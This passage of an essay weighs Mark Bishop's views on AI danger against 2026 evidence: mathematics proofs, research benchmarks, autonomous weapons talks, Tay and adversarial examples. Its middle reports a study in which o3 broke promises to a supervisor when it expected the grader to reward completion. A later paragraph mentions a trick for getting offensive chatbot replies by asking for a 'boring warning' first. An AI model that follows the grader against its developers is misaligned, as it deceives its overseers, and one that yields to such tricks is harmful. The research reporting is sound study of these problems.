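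Russell starts from the same premise as Bishop. According to a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2022), Russell holds that machines have no objectives of their own, so people must supply them. He considers this standard way of building AI a mistake because it benefits us only if we state our objectives completely and correctly. He explains that when a system optimises an objective that mentions only k of the n variables it can affect, it will often push the rest to extreme values if doing so improves its score even slightly. For example, a system told to minimise the cost of an electricity grid might cut off remote villages if its objective didn't include supplying them.

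This explains how an indifferent machine could do damage, but a takeover requires more. Russell argues that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. The six-legged robot did neither, since its algorithm only searched for leg movements. Russell's prediction concerns systems that can model their own situation and plan around obstacles, so evidence about today's models is more relevant than the robot.

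*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for one kind of goal-like behaviour in OpenAI's model o3. OpenAI trained o3 by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training reinforces whatever scores well. Such a model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

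To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then worked on a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

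| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents. The large change came from documents saying that the grader rewards honesty, so the model's honesty seems to have depended on what it expected to earn reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, its choices changed much less. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained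 to please a particular authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the correct authority each time.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the tests covered only coding, so the results are weak evidence of how often a released product would behave this way. Bishop could also object to the vocabulary. On Pondering AI, he rejected the philosopher Luciano Floridi's suggestion that reinforcement learning gives ChatGPT something like agency. In the 2021 paper, he argues that even a system that could accurately predict future states would lack the "intentional pull" behind genuinely autonomous action. He could call the grader another fitness function and say that o3 didn't want a reward, just as the robot didn't want to walk.

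The researchers could accept all of this. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which changing a model's information about the grader changes its behaviour, which doesn't require the model to feel desire. Their result still counts against Bishop's assumption that a machine turns against people only when someone explicitly programs it to. The developers chose rewards to produce a capable model, but the training also produced, as a side effect, a tendency to follow the grader against the developers' wishes.

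### Machines and experts in 2026

Bishop's arguments imply a limit on performance only in mathematics, where machines have made startling progress. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

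This doesn't formally refute Penrose, because proving one theorem shows only that a machine could prove that particular truth, and no number of such successes could show that machines can prove every mathematical truth. But the broader expectation that a lack of insight would hold machines back in ordinary mathematics now looks much weaker, since mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over a century and a half. Bishop could fairly count the proof as a success for a human working with an AI. But the humanity gap is permanent only if the human part remains necessary, and by Alpöge's account it mattered less towards the end.

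Choosing which experiments to run is closer to the abilities that would drive an intelligence explosion. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. Its advantage is recent, since the efficiency of AI models on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The comparison doesn't show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would have done better still, as Bishop predicts.

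Other results favour Bishop. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses resemble what Bishop would expect from machines that don't understand what they are doing, and a competent colleague could correct many of them. Yet two Claude models matched a contractor when analysing a data centre, so the shortfall varied with the task.

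Google DeepMind still depended on people to develop its AI in 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nonetheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Bishop claims that people will always be needed. His claim will gain support if the share of code changes needing a human stays high while the models keep improving. If that share falls towards zero without the work getting worse, the humanity gap will have failed as a prediction,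 even if Bishop is right about consciousness.

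## The danger from machines that do not understand

Whatever becomes of the humanity gap, Bishop's main worry concerns machines that people can already build, above all weapons.

### Weapons and the laws of war

In his chapter, Bishop names three duties under international humanitarian law, and doubts that "current and foreseeable" AI would let an autonomous weapon meet them reliably:

1. It must tell combatants from non-combatants.
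2. It must respond proportionately in a complex military situation.
3. It must judge when military or moral necessity justifies force at all.

He illustrates the first duty with an example from *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise that she was afraid and that the children were playing, and would hold fire. An autonomous weapon might register only two armed individuals and a third person running towards it, and attack. The report takes its reasoning from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello. They argue that identifying combatants often requires working out what people intend, which requires reading their emotions, and that a system with no emotions cannot use its own states to predict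 anyone else's.

The last step is doubtful, because a machine might learn to recognise a frightened parent from her voice and movements without ever feeling fear, much as a doctor can recognise an illness she has never had. Testing could show whether it would do so reliably in smoke or among people trying to deceive it, but Bishop cites no tests of weapons. He only states the other two duties, though they look harder for a machine because they require weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and there is no agreed list of right answers to learn from.

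Bishop's real-world example is a July 2010 report in the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes that South Korea had installed stationary robots with machine guns along its border with the North. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, praised them for having no human laziness and no fear of attackers. According to the same article, however, people in a nearby command centre operated the robots remotely, so although they kept watch automatically, they were not autonomous weapons in Bishop's sense.

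### A $23 million book about flies

Bishop also worries about what autonomous systems will do to each other when nobody is supervising them. His illustration is *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, tells how a researcher in his laboratory tried to buy a copy on Amazon. There were 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept returning to the page and worked out how the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, set their prices:

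- Once a day, profnath changed its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's.
- Some hours later, bordeebook changed its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

Starting from the first prices he saw, the rules give this sequence:

| Step | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First prices | $1.730 million | $2.198 million |
| profnath undercuts | $2.194 million | $2.198 million |
| bordeebook adds its margin | $2.194 million | $2.788 million |
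| profnath undercuts | $2.783 million | $2.788 million |
| bordeebook adds its margin | $2.783 million | $3.537 million |

Each full round multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they rose 27% a round and doubled roughly every three rounds. Ten rounds took bordeebook's price from $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed. It cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much.

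Each rule is reasonable on its own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that the second did not own the book and needed a margin to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. The prices kept rising because the two factors multiply to more than 1 and neither program had a maximum price. If bordeebook had added only 0.1% to profnath's price, the product would have been 0.9993 and the prices would have slowly fallen.

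Bishop applies the same pattern to Korea. If the North responded to the South's robots with its own, two "quasi-autonomous" robot armies would face each other, and a minor border incursion might escalate into a nuclear confrontation. The book-pricing example shows that two simple programs can produce a result that neither owner wants, but it is weaker evidence about armies. The sellers' combined rules always raised the price, whereas a military system could respond with less force than it meets, or wait for an order. A skirmish would also turn nuclear only if whoever controls the nuclear weapons reacted too, and Bishop doesn't describe how that would happen.

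In other ways the comparison understates the danger. Each round of the pricing loop took a day, and the price still reached eight figures before a seller stepped in. Armed machines could exchange fire in seconds. Their shots also could not be undone, whereas profnath could restore a sensible price overnight.

### The attempt to ban them

Bishop supported a ban on such weapons before he answered Hawking, and Hawking soon supported one too. In July 2015 Hawking signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a research group concerned with threats to humanity. The Next Web's *Musk and Hawking lead 1,000 strong call for AI weapons ban* (2015) lists Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky among the other supporters.

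The signatories' reasons for a ban differ from Bishop's. He fears that the weapons will judge badly, while they feared that effective weapons would be cheap enough for every military power to mass-produce and for terrorists and dictators to buy on the black market. Better software would therefore weaken his case for a ban and strengthen theirs.

Governments have not agreed on a treaty on AI weapons. Members of Bishop's arms control committee attended the first multilateral meeting on these weapons in Geneva in May 2014, and the talks were still under way in November 2026. Political support was broad by then. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject on 29 October. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states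 in favour of a legally binding instrument.

The conference ended on 21 November with the countries agreeing only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak outcome. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026.

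Sources differ on how far autonomous weapons have spread. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes their growing deployment, mainly as drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. Activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to choose and strike targets independently have appeared in a few instances but have not been widely rolled out. Bishop was therefore right about where the technology was heading, but the clash of robot armies he imagined has not occurred.

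### Turtles, Tay and chatbots

Bishop finds the same stupidity in civilian AI. In 2013 a Google team showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mistake a picture of a van for an ostrich. The team searched for the changes that most increased the network's error, and the same altered image often fooled a second network trained on different pictures. In 2018 other researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a specially altered surface. A classifier that almost always recognised an unaltered turtle took this one for a rifle from every viewpoint they tested. This error closely resembles the one in the toy-gun example. Bishop argues that people are not fooled because we know what turtles are and can ignore incidental details.

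Bishop's other main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. The company had added filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users. Within a day, Twitter users had taught it to post racist abuse and call for genocide. Microsoft withdrew it, released a patched version a week later, saw the same behaviour and shut it down for good. Bishop endorses the explanation that Tay could tell nouns from verbs but did not understand who Hitler was or what genocide means.

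Tay's lack of understanding doesn't explain why it failed when it did. Microsoft had developed Tay from XiaoIce, its popular Chinese chatbot, which understood no more than Tay did. But XiaoIce's designers had cleaned its databases and written replies by hand to prevent offensive conversations, and Bishop reports no similar failure. Microsoft chose to let Tay learn from strangers in public, and some of them set out to corrupt it, which its lack of understanding made possible.

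Bishop told Pondering AI in 2023 that systems like Tay "fail and will always fail". He was astonished that Microsoft had tied ChatGPT's technology to its search engine so soon, because users were already tricking ChatGPT into offensive replies. One trick was to ask for its "boring warning" first and then for the forbidden text. He doubted that the companies could easily fix this. Later events partly support him. In July 2025, nine years after Microsoft's Tay, the chatbot Grok from Musk's company xAI praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologised. But a scandal at one company doesn't show that the problem is inherent in the technology, as Bishop claimed, that every chatbot fails at the same rate, or that safeguards achieve nothing.

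His second prediction concerned the web. He pointed out that a malicious state could generate thousands of believable pages at almost no cost, claiming, say, that vaccines are a hoax. It could then link the pages so that search engines ranked them highly. He feared that within a year or two Google might return nonsense for every search, though he hoped he was exaggerating. The method was realistic. By 2025 a pro-Russian network of sites known as Pravda was publishing millions of articles a year, and chatbots sometimes repeated its claims. However, the network mostly translated and republished existing propaganda instead of inventing it. People still use Google to find reliable information, so the worst of his forecast has not come true.

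### Easy questions in 2026

Bishop's broader claim, that these systems go wrong in ways no human would, is easier to test. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

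The Google researchers started from elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same types. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. They then grouped the questions into families of four close variants. Because they chose questions that models had failed, the scores do not show how often models get easy questions wrong in general.

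The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required them to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Some fall is inevitable, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only about 89% of the time. But the lower figure is the relevant one for an employer or an army that relies on a machine, because they need it to be right every time.

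The results also help to test Bishop's diagnosis. Each of the top five models solved every family at least once, so in most cases they seem to have had the ability but failed to apply it every time, which is ordinary unreliability. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently also varied widely, from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least. On Bishop's view, none of the 18 models understands anything, so a lack of understanding cannot explain this difference, which must come from something in how engineers built and trained them.

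Other results fit his diagnosis better. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 commonsense questions and found three questions that no model ever answered correctly. That looks more like a missing ability than an occasional mistake. But the study had no human comparison group, so the claim that people find these questions trivial is an assumption.

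Bishop also suspects that models succeed by recall. He told Pondering AI that ChatGPT had once solved programming challenges by reproducing answers that programmers had posted online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) partly supports him. When the researchers reworded questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the accuracy of six models fell by 7 points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Some of the models' apparent knowledge was familiarity with the wording, but on average they kept most of their accuracy.

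### Stupidity or unreliability

These errors cannot establish that machines lack understanding in Bishop's sense. Searle's room gives perfect answers without understanding anything, so if Bishop accepts that argument, he cannot use mistakes as the test. If he did, he would have to count every improvement in reliability as a step towards understanding. The errors can, however, support the practical claim that machines fail where people do not expect it. A person who can prove a theorem can nearly always count coffee mugs, so we infer one ability from the other, but that inference is unsafe with a machine.

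Engineers can make such failures rarer without giving a machine a mind. A price ceiling would have stopped the Amazon loop, and it requires no knowledge of what a book is. But a low average error rate offers less protection against an opponent who looks for the errors, as the people who corrupted Tay and the researchers who designed the turtle did. An enemy would do the same to an autonomous weapon, and if one altered object can fool several networks, it might fool a whole fleet at once. Bishop's argument is therefore much stronger when applied to weapons than to, say, software that summarises academic papers, a use he recommends.

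This danger can exist alongside the danger from superintelligence. Hawking warned about both, and so did Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2014 Independent article with him and criticised the delay at the Geneva talks in 2026. A single machine could pose both. Kelly and colleagues point out that models contributing to advanced mathematics still fail at simple tasks. Such a system could be capable enough that people put it in charge of something important, and still make a mistake there that a child would avoid.
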